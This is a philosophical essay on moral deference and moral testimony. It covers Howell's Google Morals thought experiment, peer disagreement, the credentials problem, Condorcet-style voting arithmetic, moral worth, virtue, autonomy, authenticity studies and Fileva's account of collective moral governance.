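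Hills discusses an example from Karen Jones about Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but recognises only blatant cases. Some women he knows tell him that certain men are sexist. He can't see why they think so, but Jones argues that he should believe them anyway. Peter's deference is harder to classify as pure or impure than John's, because John is biased about one student, while Peter has a lasting weakness in the kind of judgement the question calls for. If every such weakness makes deference impure, nobody who rightly thinks another person has better moral judgement can defer purely. Otherwise, some pure deference looks quite sensible.

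How often someone defers also matters. In Matheson's example, a historian called Melanie meets an ethicist who has spent most of her career studying the moral case for vegetarianism. Melanie asks for the ethicist's conclusion but not her arguments, and comes to believe that eating meat is wrong. Howell's character Gary doesn't trust his own moral intuitions and consults Google Morals on every moral question he meets. The definition applies to one belief at a time, so it treats Melanie's belief and each of Gary's alike. But Gary seems much stranger, perhaps because Melanie has plenty of moral views of her own to compare with the new one. Even Gary can't defer about everything, however. As Howell notes, he needs some moral sense to recognise a moral question, and whether to defer is itself a moral question.

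### Deferring to oneself

People can also defer to their past selves. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who finds out that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should obviously accept this. But if he finds out that he used to believe abortion was wrong, adopting that belief seems problematic. Worries about liars and manipulators don't explain the difference, because he has no reason to think his past self was trying to deceive him.

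This intuition seems less secure than the one about Google Morals. People often forget arguments and keep the conclusions. It isn't obviously strange for a woman who spent a year thinking about abortion to trust the view she reached, even if she can no longer remember her reasons. Howell's amnesiac may seem odder because he has lost all his old values, so the belief is unconnected to anything else he now cares about. Howell says the same about a future self. Someone who learned that she would one day think abortion wrong would have no reason to expect that view to fit the rest of her present character.

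Deferring to an idealised version of oneself is a more remote case. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an online essay, considers people who give less weight to their present moral intuitions than to what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". It presents this as sensible whether or not moral realism is true. If there are objective moral facts, a person's idealised self can hopefully find them, and if there are none, the conclusions are still in some sense her own.

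Deferring to an idealised self seems less troubling than using Google Morals, because the idealised self would see the reasons. But the person herself doesn't see them yet, and she can only guess what she would conclude. There may also be no single conclusion, since according to the essay she could arrive at different values depending on the order in which she met the arguments or the people she discussed them with. She would then have several idealised selves who disagreed, and would need her present judgement to choose between them.

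### What the oddness might show

McGrath's argument may be sound, and there may be no independent moral facts. Emotivists, for instance, think that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. If there are no such facts, Stephanie has no moral information to give John, and his deference about the slap is pointless. But impure deference should then seem just as pointless. A drunk man who asks a sober friend whether he owes someone an apology would also be looking for information that doesn't exist, yet his question seems sensible.

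General scepticism about moral truth and knowledge doesn't fit the intuition either. Hills points out that a sceptic should stop making moral judgements altogether. But people who dislike moral deference think it important to make up their own minds, which would make no sense if there were nothing to get right.

Subjectivists think that when a person calls something wrong, she is reporting her own disapproval. This would explain why John shouldn't ask Stephanie whether eating meat is wrong, since he knows best what he disapproves of. But suppose he hears a colleague say that eating meat is wrong, and asks Stephanie whether the colleague is right. According to subjectivism, he is asking about the colleague's attitudes, which Stephanie may know better than he does. Relying on her answer should then be as ordinary as relying on her for the date of the colleague's birthday, but it seems just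 as odd as relying on her answer to his first question.

Constructivists think that moral truths come from the commitments or reasoning of the people who act on them. This may not explain why moral deference seems odd. Deference may treat morality as a set of facts to look up, but people also make the rules of etiquette, and nobody objects to asking a well-mannered friend how to address a bishop. Davia and Palmira add that some constructivists face McGrath's puzzle themselves. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that anyone who acts is committed to the same moral law. Some people could be better than others at working out what that law requires, so it should be possible to defer to them.

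A realist can instead question the second premise of McGrath's argument. If there are moral experts, asking them should be a good way to find out what is right, but it could still be objectionable in some other way. Reading a friend's diary is a reliable way to find out what she thinks, but it is still wrong. Most people who find John's deference odd seem to be criticising John, not doubting that Stephanie could know the answer. If that is right, the oddness doesn't count against moral facts.

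Davia and Palmira defend objective morality in a different way. In pure deference, neither person knows more of the relevant non-moral facts or can think more clearly, so they argue that the two are equally well placed to judge, or "epistemic peers". Some philosophers think that a person who disagrees with a peer should move towards the peer's view or suspend judgement, but even they don't require her to replace her view with the peer's. So John's mistake is to treat an equal as an expert, which would be a mistake in geography too.

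This explains the slap well, but it assumes that people who share the non-moral facts and think equally clearly have the same evidence about morality. Davia and Palmira admit that realists who believe in irreducible moral facts would need a further argument for this, because one person might be better acquainted with those facts than another. The explanation also has difficulty with Google Morals, because the app is far more reliable than its users and relying on it still seems wrong. The app's reliability makes it unlikely, too, that the oddness comes only from the difficulty of identifying experts.

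Perhaps true moral beliefs aren't all that matters. Many philosophers think that people who defer lack moral understanding or some part of good character. Matheson suggests that wrestling with life's big questions is valuable in itself, which would explain why it also seems odd to defer about God and free will. But Fletcher borrows McGrath's case of someone who has thought carefully about the death penalty and either considers it permissible or remains undecided. She then comes to believe that it is wrong only because another person says so. Fletcher finds her deference problematic even though she has done the wrestling. Matheson thinks that even people who have thought hard about a question should defer when the experts agree, so he would have to treat any remaining oddness in such a case as misleading.

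It is also possible that the oddness shows nothing about deference. Hills reports Paulina Sliwa's suggestion that the standard examples often involve people who don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. Their ignorance is disturbing, but asking someone is a sensible way to correct it. This explains the reaction to a person who has to ask whether torturing babies is wrong well. It works less well for Melanie, because someone can be unsure whether eating meat is wrong without being ignorant of anything basic.

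## Epistemic costs of taking moral judgements from others

Melanie, the historian who came to believe that eating meat is wrong because an ethicist told her so, may have picked a poor way of finding out the truth, even if she did nothing to be ashamed of. She had to decide whom to trust on a question she couldn't answer herself, and she can't say what supports the belief she now holds. These problems are epistemic because they affect what she knows and how likely she is to be right, whether or not they also affect her character.

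### Choosing an adviser

A patient who knows no medicine can still find a good doctor, because doctors have to pass exams and the patients of good ones tend to get better. Moral advisers have no comparable credentials. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out McGrath's argument that there is no uncontroversial "independent check" on who is getting moral questions right. Moral philosophers have examined the arguments at length and still disagree, and the people whom different cultures admire as wise disagree too. It is also unclear what good moral training would be. McGrath finds a childhood with virtuous people who spend little time on arguments just as plausible as a series of ethics courses.

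Without an agreed test, a person has to use her own moral judgement to choose an adviser. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Anyone who can tell whether an adviser's answers to hard moral questions are correct hardly needs the adviser. Suppose Melanie had asked three ethicists about abortion and trusted the one who agreed with her. That would not have helped if her own moral views were poor. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. That makes the problem harder, because Melanie is probably even worse at judging theories than at judging answers.

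*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But they disagreed about what it consists of, and they were partly judging their own profession.

Still, people can sometimes recognise a better judge without already knowing the answers. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, discusses an example from David Enoch in which emotion easily sways Enoch's judgement about war, while a colleague thinks more carefully. They have often disagreed at first about a particular military action, and Enoch has later come to agree with the colleague. He therefore has good reason to expect the colleague to be right next time. But Enoch judges the colleague's record by his own later opinions, so a colleague who was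 merely persuasive would do just as well.

Bias is often easier to spot. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) describes Tom and Sara, who are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more than Sara's. The couple will have to cover any shortfall, so they have an interest in deciding that it's fair. They can see without a moral theory that a friend with no money at stake is better placed to judge. McGrath accepts that, in a similar historical case, abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests in the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement.

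Sherman adds dogmatism and attachment to the status quo as signs of a worse judge. A fault counts against an opponent only if nearly everyone would recognise it as a fault, including the opponent on reflection, and if something explains why the opponent hasn't noticed it. Dogmatism meets these conditions, because people who never reconsider their views can't correct their mistakes. Sherman can't count it against opponents that they haven't heard the same moving sermons, because they would call the sermons indoctrination. Inconsistency is another warning sign, but consistency is little evidence of good judgement, since Sherman grants that defenders of slavery could have stated their position without contradicting themselves.

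These signs are better for ruling advisers out than for choosing one. Melanie can avoid an ethicist who takes money from the meat industry or has never read a critic, but she may still be left with a dozen honest, open-minded ethicists who disagree with one another.

### Deferring to an equal

Even a careful search may find nobody better placed to judge than the person searching. Davia and Palmira think this is true in all the cases that make moral deference look suspicious, such as John's reliance on Stephanie about the slap.

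Suppose John is 20% confident that slapping his colleague was permissible, and Stephanie is 80% confident. Splitting the difference would move him to 50%, whereas deferring to her would move him to 80% and give no weight to his own reasoning, which is as good as hers. If John has no evidence because he has never considered the question, then according to Davia and Palmira, Stephanie has none either, since she is his peer, and relying on someone with no evidence is a mistake on any subject.

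This answer shows that the explanation covers little. The ethicist Melanie defers to knows many arguments about meat that she has never heard, so the two aren't peers, yet her deference is a standard example of deference that seems odd. Davia and Palmira accept that moral experts may exist outside the cases they discuss, and that deferring to such experts may sometimes be unobjectionable.

The result also depends on how many people count as peers. Sherman takes McGrath to think that people should regard everyone else as a peer on disputed moral questions, and works out what follows if every opinion counts equally. Based on a 2014 Gallup poll, an American should then more or less suspend judgement about abortion but become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority think so. If she counted everyone on earth, she might become unsure whether women should be equal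 to men, and if she also counted the dead, she might even doubt that slavery was wrong.

The shared judgement of a thousand peers may be enough to defer to, even though one peer's isn't. Most people would rather conclude that many of those who defended slavery were worse judges than defer to them, but then they need a way to tell better judges from worse ones.

### Noticing mistakes and judging new cases

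Suppose someone offers Melanie oysters. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, oysters may be fine, since they may feel nothing. If it is wrong because farming harms the environment, the answer depends on how people farm oysters. Melanie doesn't know which reason the ethicist had in mind, so she can't tell whether the verdict applies to oysters. Fritz reports Alison Hills's view that understanding why something is wrong includes being able to draw the right conclusion in similar cases.

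Melanie is also less able to notice if the ethicist was mistaken. If the ethicist's case relied on a false figure about conditions on farms, Melanie could read the correction in a newspaper without realising that it was relevant to her belief. Howell similarly worries that a belief taken on trust is isolated from the reasons and intuitions behind a person's other moral beliefs, so the person is less likely to notice subtle conflicts between them. Melanie might give up beef but keep buying leather shoes without wondering whether the same objection applies.

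But what Melanie already knows protects her from gross errors, though not from subtle ones. Sliwa gives the example of a trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. No sensible patient would take it, because even a reliable person's word is only one piece of evidence and the patient knows something about cyanide. Melanie would likewise notice something wrong if the ethicist told her to starve her cat.

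Melanie could also ask for the ethicist's reasons. Hills doesn't think accepting an explanation on trust amounts to understanding it, but if Melanie learned that the objection was animal suffering, she would at least know what to find out about oysters. In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. A good adviser can often do both, by giving an answer now and helping the listener see the reasons for it later.

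People who think for themselves often can't give reasons either. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out how hard it has been to explain why people judge versions of the trolley problem differently. Many feel sure that it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save them. Few philosophers tell them to ignore such intuitions. If a person can't say why she finds pushing wrong, she may be no better than Melanie at noticing a mistake or judging a new case.

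### Copying within a group

Fileva thinks that most accounts of what is wrong with deference pay too much attention to the individual. People expect to get closest to the truth in physics by leaving the work to specialists, but in morality, at least in many Western societies, they expect everyone to contribute arguments and intuitions. If everyone trusted a single moral authority instead, that person might be selfish or bad, and even a very wise person couldn't consider every relevant point of view.

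Fileva gives the example of a reviewer who is well qualified to judge a manuscript but knows that the second reviewer is even better qualified. It would generally be inappropriate for the first reviewer just to adopt the second's verdict. One reason might be that the editor would then get only one opinion from the two reports.

A group can become less reliable when its members copy one person's moral judgement. Suppose eleven people vote on whether a war is just. Each has a 60% chance of being right and thinks the question through alone, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh instead, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60% of the time.

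| How the eleven people judge | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All separately | 75% |
| Two copy a third, and the other eight judge separately | 70% |
| Four copy a fifth, and the other six judge separately | 62% |
| Ten copy the eleventh | 60% |

Most of the damage occurs well before everyone copies. If five of eleven people vote together, they win unless the other six all vote against them.

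Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The benefit of judging separately grows with the size of the group, and with 101 such judges the majority is right about 98% of the time. But the result assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are unrelated. If each of the eleven had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, and they would do better if they all copied any one member. People who grew up in the same society also share many prejudices, so a real group may gain much less from voting even if nobody defers.

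Copying can also be the better policy if one person is a much better judge than the rest. Suppose one of the eleven is right 90% of the time. If the others copy her, the vote is right 90% of the time, compared with about 81% if they all judge separately. Copying is better only if she is right more than about 79% of the time and the others know who she is.

The group can also avoid the loss if all eleven people vote separately and then adopt the majority's view. Each person's chance of being right then rises from 60% to 75%. So the calculation is an argument only against deferring before enough people have made up their own minds.

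### Practice

Fileva also thinks that expecting everyone to judge encourages people to develop their moral reasoning rather than habitually leave it to others. Someone who always asks for advice may do badly when she has to decide alone. Sliwa agrees that practice matters and compares some kinds of moral judgement to reading X-rays. A doctor has to see many images before she can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches. Similarly, someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to see when a situation is unfair.

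But Sliwa argues that deferring can itself be a way to learn. A trainee is wise to ask her supervisor about an unclear X-ray, and a person who can't tell whether her emails sound rude may improve by relying on a friend who can. How much someone learns probably depends on how they defer. A trainee who makes her own diagnosis before asking can find out where she went wrong, but she may learn very little if she just copies the supervisor's answer into the patient's notes.

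The evidence on both sides is thin. Fileva and Sliwa argue from how people acquire skills in general, not from studies of people who deferred for years and then had to judge alone. The comparison with X-rays is also imperfect, because later tests often show whether the trainee was right, while no test shows whether a war was just. A person who practises moral judgement for years may only become more confident in her mistakes if nobody can correct her.

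### The case for treating moral testimony like any other

In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) rejects the idea that moral testimony is a poorer source of justified belief than non-moral testimony. McShane defends the No Difference Thesis, which holds that the two do not differ in principle in how they pass on justification, and argues that all the main theories of testimony support it.

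Hume's followers hold that we need positive reasons to trust what someone tells us. A person whose friend has given her sound moral advice for twenty years has such reasons. Reid's principle, which permits trust more readily, makes no exception for moral statements. A critic who wants one has to explain what is special about morality.

Ordinary life also seems to support the thesis, since people take moral advice all the time, as Sreenivasan (2015) points out in *A Plea for Moral Deference*. Hills answers that taking advice differs from deferring, because a person who takes advice uses it to guide her own reflection. Sliwa doesn't think this distinction separates good cases from bad ones. If Tom and Sara reconsider their friend's answer, the self-interest that made them ask may lead them to explain it away, so they may do better to accept it without further reflection.

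Sliwa attributes the problem in cases like Melanie's to controversy over the moral question. Suppose the buyer of a supposed Monet learns that experts disagree about whether it is genuine. He can't settle the question by believing whichever expert he happens to ask, but nobody concludes from this that testimony about art is worthless. Melanie's position is similar, since another ethicist might have told her that eating meat is permissible.

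Fileva objects that this leaves little room for acceptable deference. A person who has to ask about an uncontroversial moral question shows a serious defect, and any answer they get to a controversial one is unreliable. But many everyday questions, such as Tom and Sara's about the wedding, are neither obvious nor publicly disputed, and these may be the ones people most often ask for advice about.

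The No Difference Thesis is plausible as a claim about principle, but it doesn't imply that moral advice is as easy to use well as medical advice. Even if both can pass on knowledge, a person who can't tell which moral advisers are reliable will gain less knowledge from moral advice.

### Whether to ignore disagreement

If people shouldn't take their moral beliefs from others, perhaps they should also ignore others who disagree with them. Hills argues for something close to this. Suppose Melanie had been sure that eating meat was permissible before she met the ethicist. On Hills's view, Melanie may change her mind if she learns something that could explain why eating meat is wrong, such as new facts about how farms treat animals. But the ethicist's disagreement alone doesn't explain why it is wrong, so Melanie should give it no weight. Otherwise, Hills thinks, her moral beliefs won't rest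 on the right reasons.

The 2013 Philosophy, et cetera blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* accepts that testimony provides at best knowledge, not understanding. This makes relying on testimony less than ideal, but it doesn't show that people would do better to disregard it.

Fritz distinguishes three ways Melanie could respond when she hears that the ethicist disagrees. She could become less confident, suspend judgement, or adopt the ethicist's view because the ethicist holds it. Only the last is deference, so an argument against deference doesn't automatically count against the other two.

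Fritz tests Hills's argument by comparing two people who both base their moral beliefs on careful thought about the reasons. Ephraim ignores what others think. Wanda becomes slightly less confident in a belief when she learns that most people who have considered the question for longer than she has disagree with her, but she never loses enough confidence to give up the belief. She can still explain her beliefs, apply them to new cases and act on them for the right reasons, so her humility doesn't reduce the understanding that Hills values.

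Suspending judgement does more harm to moral understanding, because a person can't understand why something is wrong if she no longer believes that it is. But people also suspend judgement when they need time to think, and nobody objects to that. Fritz argues that anyone who wants to understand morality must also want to avoid seeming to understand something false, and disagreement can be a sign that she has made a mistake.

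Howell's worry about isolated beliefs doesn't apply either, because someone who becomes less confident hasn't added a belief. She also hasn't avoided any reasoning she ought to have done for herself. As Fritz points out, it would be strange to look for an argument that justified being exactly 20% less confident.

It may still seem arbitrary to let other people's opinions move someone as far as suspending judgement but no further. Fritz suggests that disagreement might determine how confident a person should be, while a stricter standard governs whether they should form a definite moral belief. That is a possible view, but Fritz only sketches it and doesn't say why the standard should be stricter for morality.

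Matheson would have Melanie rely more on other people's opinions. Even people who have thought hard should defer when the experts agree, and they should suspend judgement only when the experts disagree. On this view, a student who thinks hard and concludes that vaccines cause autism has done something worthwhile but shouldn't keep the belief. This is good advice about vaccines, but it is harder to follow in ethics, where Melanie would first have to decide whose agreement counts.

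The ethicist's opinion can affect what Melanie does even if she never adopts it. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, a small credence that eating meat is a grave wrong could be enough to make her stop.

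## Moral costs of letting others judge for you

Suppose the ethicist is right about meat and Melanie has excellent reasons to trust her. Melanie then has a true belief from a good source, and she does the right thing if she stops eating meat. Many philosophers think she still lacks something, though they disagree about what.

Few critics of moral deference say that it is always wrong. Howell compares it to using a flat-head screwdriver because there is no Phillips in the toolbox, which can be the right thing to do and still be second best. Crisp defends pessimism about moral deference as the view that something counts against deferring, though other considerations may outweigh it.

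### Understanding and moral worth

Hills thinks Melanie lacks moral understanding, which consists of several abilities that Howell lists. If Melanie understood why eating meat is wrong, she could follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She could also work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do both for similar cases, such as wearing leather.

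Understanding matters partly because of moral worth, the credit a person deserves for acting rightly. A shopkeeper who gives a child the correct change only to protect his reputation does the right thing but deserves little credit. The argument against deference is then:

1. An action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Nobody can act for those reasons without understanding why the action is right.
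3. A person who defers doesn't have this understanding.
4. So her right actions lack full moral worth.

The third premise may seem too strong. Sliwa points out that a speaker can pass on a reason along with a verdict, for example by telling someone that what she is about to do is wrong because it is cruel. Fileva answers that the premise is arguably true by definition, because someone who sees well enough why a claim is true no longer believes it on another person's word.

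The second premise is more doubtful. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that a person who learns a moral reason from someone else can act for that very reason. Howell imagines that Sally and Bobby learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells it because lying is wrong, and Howell thinks she acts for the right reason. Hills could reply that the wrongness of lying comes from something else, perhaps the harm to the person deceived, which Sally may never have thought about.

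Sliwa objects less to the conclusion than to the lesson people draw from it. In one example, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake but can't decide whether to ruin his new suit by saving her. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sliwa argues that phoning was itself morally worthy, because Sam wanted to do the right thing and had reason to think his friend was more likely to know what it was. If he had trusted his own judgement and happened to be right, he would have deserved blame for taking the risk. If the rescue lacks anything, that is because Sam didn't already know what to do. Sliwa compares him to a weak swimmer who calls to a friend to jump in, and it would be odd to ask whether the weak swimmer deserves full credit for saving the child.

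This is a good reason for Sam to phone. But someone who dives in at the sight of the child still deserves a kind of credit that Sam doesn't. The argument's conclusion may therefore be true, but it gives nobody a reason to refuse help.

However, lack of understanding can't be the whole problem. Howell describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether needless pain is bad and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. Once he has the answers, he can explain his conclusions and apply them to new cases better than most people. He seems to have every ability on Hills's list. Yet he seems a worse moral agent than Ursula, who can't explain her views or follow a sophisticated argument but reliably does the right thing and feels as she should.

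Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, adds that understanding is a poor basis for a general case against deferring because it is hard to achieve. Such a case would give Melanie less reason to think for herself about torture than about meat if she could probably come to understand the ethics of meat but not the ethics of torture. It would also give people with no training in philosophy less reason than philosophers to think for themselves about anything difficult. Besides, Melanie often can't tell how likely she is to come to understand an issue.

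### Virtue and feeling

Howell appeals to virtue to explain why Ursula seems better than Urkel. Howell uses the word in a roughly Aristotelian sense, to mean a lasting disposition to act, feel and think in certain ways. A generous person gives when she should, believes that she should, and is glad to do it. Someone who gives just as much on a priest's advice, and resents every gift, isn't generous. A belief taken on trust doesn't come from the right feelings and motives, and it seldom produces them. So a person who defers can do the right thing every time and still lack the virtues that normally lead people to do it.

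Deference can reveal a fault of character or help preserve one. A person who has to ask whether suffering is bad presumably doesn't react to suffering as other people do. A person who learns from someone else that strangers' needs matter as much as her family's may believe it and still feel nothing for strangers. But Howell doesn't think good feelings are enough. Aristotle distinguished natural virtue, which Ursula has, from full virtue, which also requires understanding.

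Kant described a man whose own sorrow has left him with no sympathy for others, but who still helps them out of duty. Kant thought the man's action had genuine moral worth. If Kant was right, feeling seems less important than Howell suggests. Howell can agree about the action, because his complaint is about the person, and a man who feels nothing for the people he helps does seem to lack something.

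It is harder to explain why nobody objects when people who think for themselves have the same gap. In Fileva's example, someone judges for good reasons that a disaster in a distant country is terrible but isn't distraught about it, and nobody thinks she formed her belief in the wrong way. Fileva also points out that a method, such as trusting one's gut feelings, can fall short of what a perfectly wise person would do without being inappropriate.

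Fletcher connects feeling more closely with moral judgement itself. A tourist on her way to a boxing match learns from her friend Ruth that the stadium is on 21st Street, and then that watching boxing is wrong. If someone asks her the way, she can reply, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me." But "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke. Fletcher's explanation has two premises:

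1. Judging that something is wrong involves either having a feeling such as anger, guilt or resentment, or believing that such a feeling is fitting.
2. People can't easily form these feelings on someone's bare word.

If both are true, a person who defers either hasn't fully made the judgement or believes a feeling is fitting but doesn't have it.

The second premise is plausible. Someone who hears only that Colin is admirable can believe it, but she can hardly admire him until she knows something about him. The account also explains why, outside morality, it seems odd to believe that a painting is beautiful on someone's word, but not to learn from Ruth that the Spanish word *soñoliento* means sleepy.

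But it does more to explain why deference seems odd than why anyone should avoid it. Fletcher grants that a person who has reasoned her way to the view that eating meat is wrong may still be unable to blame people who eat it. Her feelings don't yet match her belief, and giving up the belief would hardly be an improvement. The same may be true of Melanie.

### Autonomy and responsibility

In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant criticised people for remaining immature, which he defined as being unable to use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blamed this mainly on laziness and cowardice, and he mocked people who relied on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet.

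In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Robert Paul Wolff argues that people are responsible for what they do because they can choose and can reason about their choices. Taking responsibility means working out for oneself what one ought to do, so a responsible person may listen to advice but decides for herself whether it is good. Someone who just does as she is told gives up her autonomy, or self-government. She can't give up her responsibility, because she can still choose, so she has to answer for an act she never judged for herself.

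Howell asks which actions of a person who defers are supposed to lack autonomy. She freely chose to defer, and she is free to act on the answer or not. Fileva distinguishes direct autonomy, which is settling a question oneself, from indirect autonomy, which is choosing whom to trust. A person who defers keeps indirect autonomy. A critic could insist that morality requires direct autonomy, but people who follow hunches they can't explain also lack it.

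Autonomy also doesn't explain why morality should differ from other subjects, since Kant's own examples include a doctor. Julia Driver raised a related doubt in *Autonomy and the Asymmetry Problem for Moral Expertise* (2006). A borrowed opinion about art is no more the borrower's own than a borrowed moral opinion, yet people accept experts on art more readily than experts on morality. Howell attributes to Driver roughly the view that moral advisers are harder to trust because they may be ignorant or want to manipulate the listener.

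The autonomy account fits best when someone stops judging altogether. Sliwa describes Maria, who has so little self-confidence that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. But Sliwa finds it just as troubling if Maria lets him decide what she eats and wears, so the problem seems to be her general dependence on him.

Wolff's claim that people can't give away their responsibility is more convincing than his demand for independent judgement. As Fileva notes, a parent who takes a sick child to a holistic healer instead of a doctor is still responsible for the child's health. Sliwa's character Susan asks her mother about every hard moral decision and blames her mother whenever the choice turns out to be wrong. Few people would accept that excuse. Fileva also discusses Bates and Williams, two soldiers in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who refuse to judge whether the king's war is just. Bates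 says that if the cause is wrong, their obedience clears them of the crime. But they are still fighting in the war, and their obedience doesn't lessen the harm to the people they kill.

A person can have to answer for an act without deserving blame for it. Suppose a woman must decide whether to end her brother's life support. She asks the most careful person she knows, follows the advice, and later learns that it was mistaken. People can fairly ask her to explain what she did. "I asked the best judge I could find" may be a good answer, and Knutzen agrees that deference can sometimes be a defence against blame. But it would be a poor answer if she had picked someone who always told her what she wanted to hear.

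If the adviser deliberately misled her, he deserves most of the blame. If he was honest but careless, it is less clear how they should share the blame. Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether a listener can pass blame, or requests for justification, to the speaker, and ends with an account of shared agency. If the adviser and the woman act together, both may have to answer for the decision, he for what he said and she for relying on it. So responsibility gives people a strong reason to choose advisers carefully and a much weaker one to do without them.

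### Authenticity

People can regret having handed over their judgement even if nobody blames them. Fileva quotes the butler Stevens from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted the wisdom of his employer, Lord Darlington, and realised too late that Darlington had been misguided. Stevens reflects that Darlington at least made his own mistakes, but that he himself can't even say that.

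Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, traces the unease about moral deference to the ideal of being true to oneself. A person's moral beliefs are part of who she is, and being true to herself means living by convictions that are really hers. If she takes a conviction from someone else, she seems inauthentic. She doesn't seem inauthentic when she takes someone's word about the weather, because her beliefs about the weather aren't part of who she is.

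Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether people think this way. In the first of two experiments, 451 people in the United States read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. In one version she thinks the matter through and agrees, and in the other she just believes her friend. She becomes a vegetarian in both.

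On a scale from 1 to 5, participants felt less positive about Eleanor when she deferred (2.86 versus 3.60). They were also much less inclined to agree that she was being true to herself (2.50 versus 3.82). In Brick's analysis, the difference in authenticity ratings accounted for about three quarters of the difference in feelings.

The second experiment had about 900 participants and used a 1-to-7 scale. It added two versions in which Eleanor wants to know how to cook meat, and her friend recommends a searing pan.

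| | Eleanor looks into it herself | Eleanor takes her friend's word |
|---|---|---|
| Whether eating meat is wrong: feelings about her | 4.81 | 4.11 |
| Whether eating meat is wrong: "true to herself" | 5.09 | 3.59 |
| How to cook meat: feelings about her | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| How to cook meat: "true to herself" | 5.60 | 4.85 |

Participants thought Eleanor was somewhat less true to herself when she relied on her friend about cooking, but they didn't like her any less. They did like her less when she relied on her friend about morality, though their ratings were still close to the neutral score of 4.

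The results fit Mogensen's explanation, but other explanations are possible. Only the story about moral deference says that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", which makes her sound lazy. Participants who disliked this may have called what she did untrue to herself for that reason. Brick mentions a study by James Andow, who found that people are less likely to count a moral belief as knowledge when it rests on testimony. Perhaps some of Brick's participants thought that Eleanor had poor grounds for her belief.

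Even if authenticity explains the unease, it may not justify it. Peter, who can't see why the women he knows call certain men sexist, may be less true to himself if he believes them, but he should believe them anyway. Fileva argues that moral considerations easily override authenticity, so authenticity can't explain why people shouldn't always defer if that would bring them closer to the truth. Mogensen also doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny, and so thinks the explanation helps optimists about deference. *Recovering Authenticity* (Brick 2022) responds to such worries with a revised theory of authenticity, which is also meant to explain why people seem to need to see an artwork for themselves before they can judge it.

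### Moral judgement as a shared task

Fileva rejects all these accounts. People accept a judgement based on someone's own reasoning without feeling, or on her own feeling without reasons, but they object when she relies on someone else's reasoning or feeling.

Under Fileva's alternative, collective moral governance, each adult has a duty to contribute to the community's moral thinking by exercising her own judgement, much as people expect citizens to take part in politics. If people could settle moral questions just by citing someone else's authority, many would stop doing their part. So there is a presumption against moral deference, which a good enough reason can overcome. No such presumption applies to arithmetic, so a diner can let a friend work out the tip just for convenience.

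This presumption isn't universal. Fileva notes that communities guided by scripture or by respect for elders may encourage deference, and the philosopher John Kekes defends a way of life in which people rely on moral authorities. Fileva objects that people born into such a community would have to defer even when they thought they could see the truth better than the authority.

Collective governance doesn't explain every case of odd deference. A hermit who will never speak to anyone again could look up all his moral views on Google Morals. The community would lose nothing, but his deference would seem as odd as anyone's. A person could also contribute her judgement by telling everyone what she thinks, and still defer by privately adopting a better judge's view.

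Knutzen agrees that a community needs independent minds to correct its moral norms, but also asks what each person needs to take a full part in morality. One requirement is being able to justify their views to others. For example, Tammy is a vegetarian because Sam told her that eating meat is wrong. If someone challenges her, she can look for arguments, but they won't be her reasons for holding the view.

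People who let others judge for them can also fail to see the point of moral rules. Knutzen imagines a society that ostracises anyone who doesn't hop on one foot at bus stops, although nobody knows why they should. Moral rules can be just as hard to escape, but people can usually find out what they are for, and someone who follows them without knowing this remains partly an outsider.

These considerations count more against keeping a borrowed belief than against acquiring one. Suppose a woman believes on a friend's word that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction. If she later thinks about it and understands why it would be wrong, it hardly matters how she got the belief. Knutzen finds it disappointing if the friend's word is still her only reason twenty years later, though nobody would mind if she still relied on the friend for facts about the foxes' mating habits.

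But suppose she is a nurse who works long shifts and never gets round to thinking about foxes. She isn't obviously at fault, and Knutzen allows that people sometimes have more important things to do than reflect. Since most people are busy and there are many moral questions, this exception could cover much of what they believe.

Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, argues that the problem with moral deference is doing it repeatedly. The capacity for practical deliberation, or working out what to do, is valuable both for its results and for its own sake. A person who repeatedly defers neither exercises nor develops this capacity, and to that extent her deference is bad. The same reasoning applies to someone who always lets other people decide what would make her own life go well.

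This argument is weakest against people who habitually defer on only one subject. A family doctor who always takes a colleague's word on the ethics of war may still deliberate every day about what she owes her patients. Deciding whom to trust, and when, also takes deliberation.

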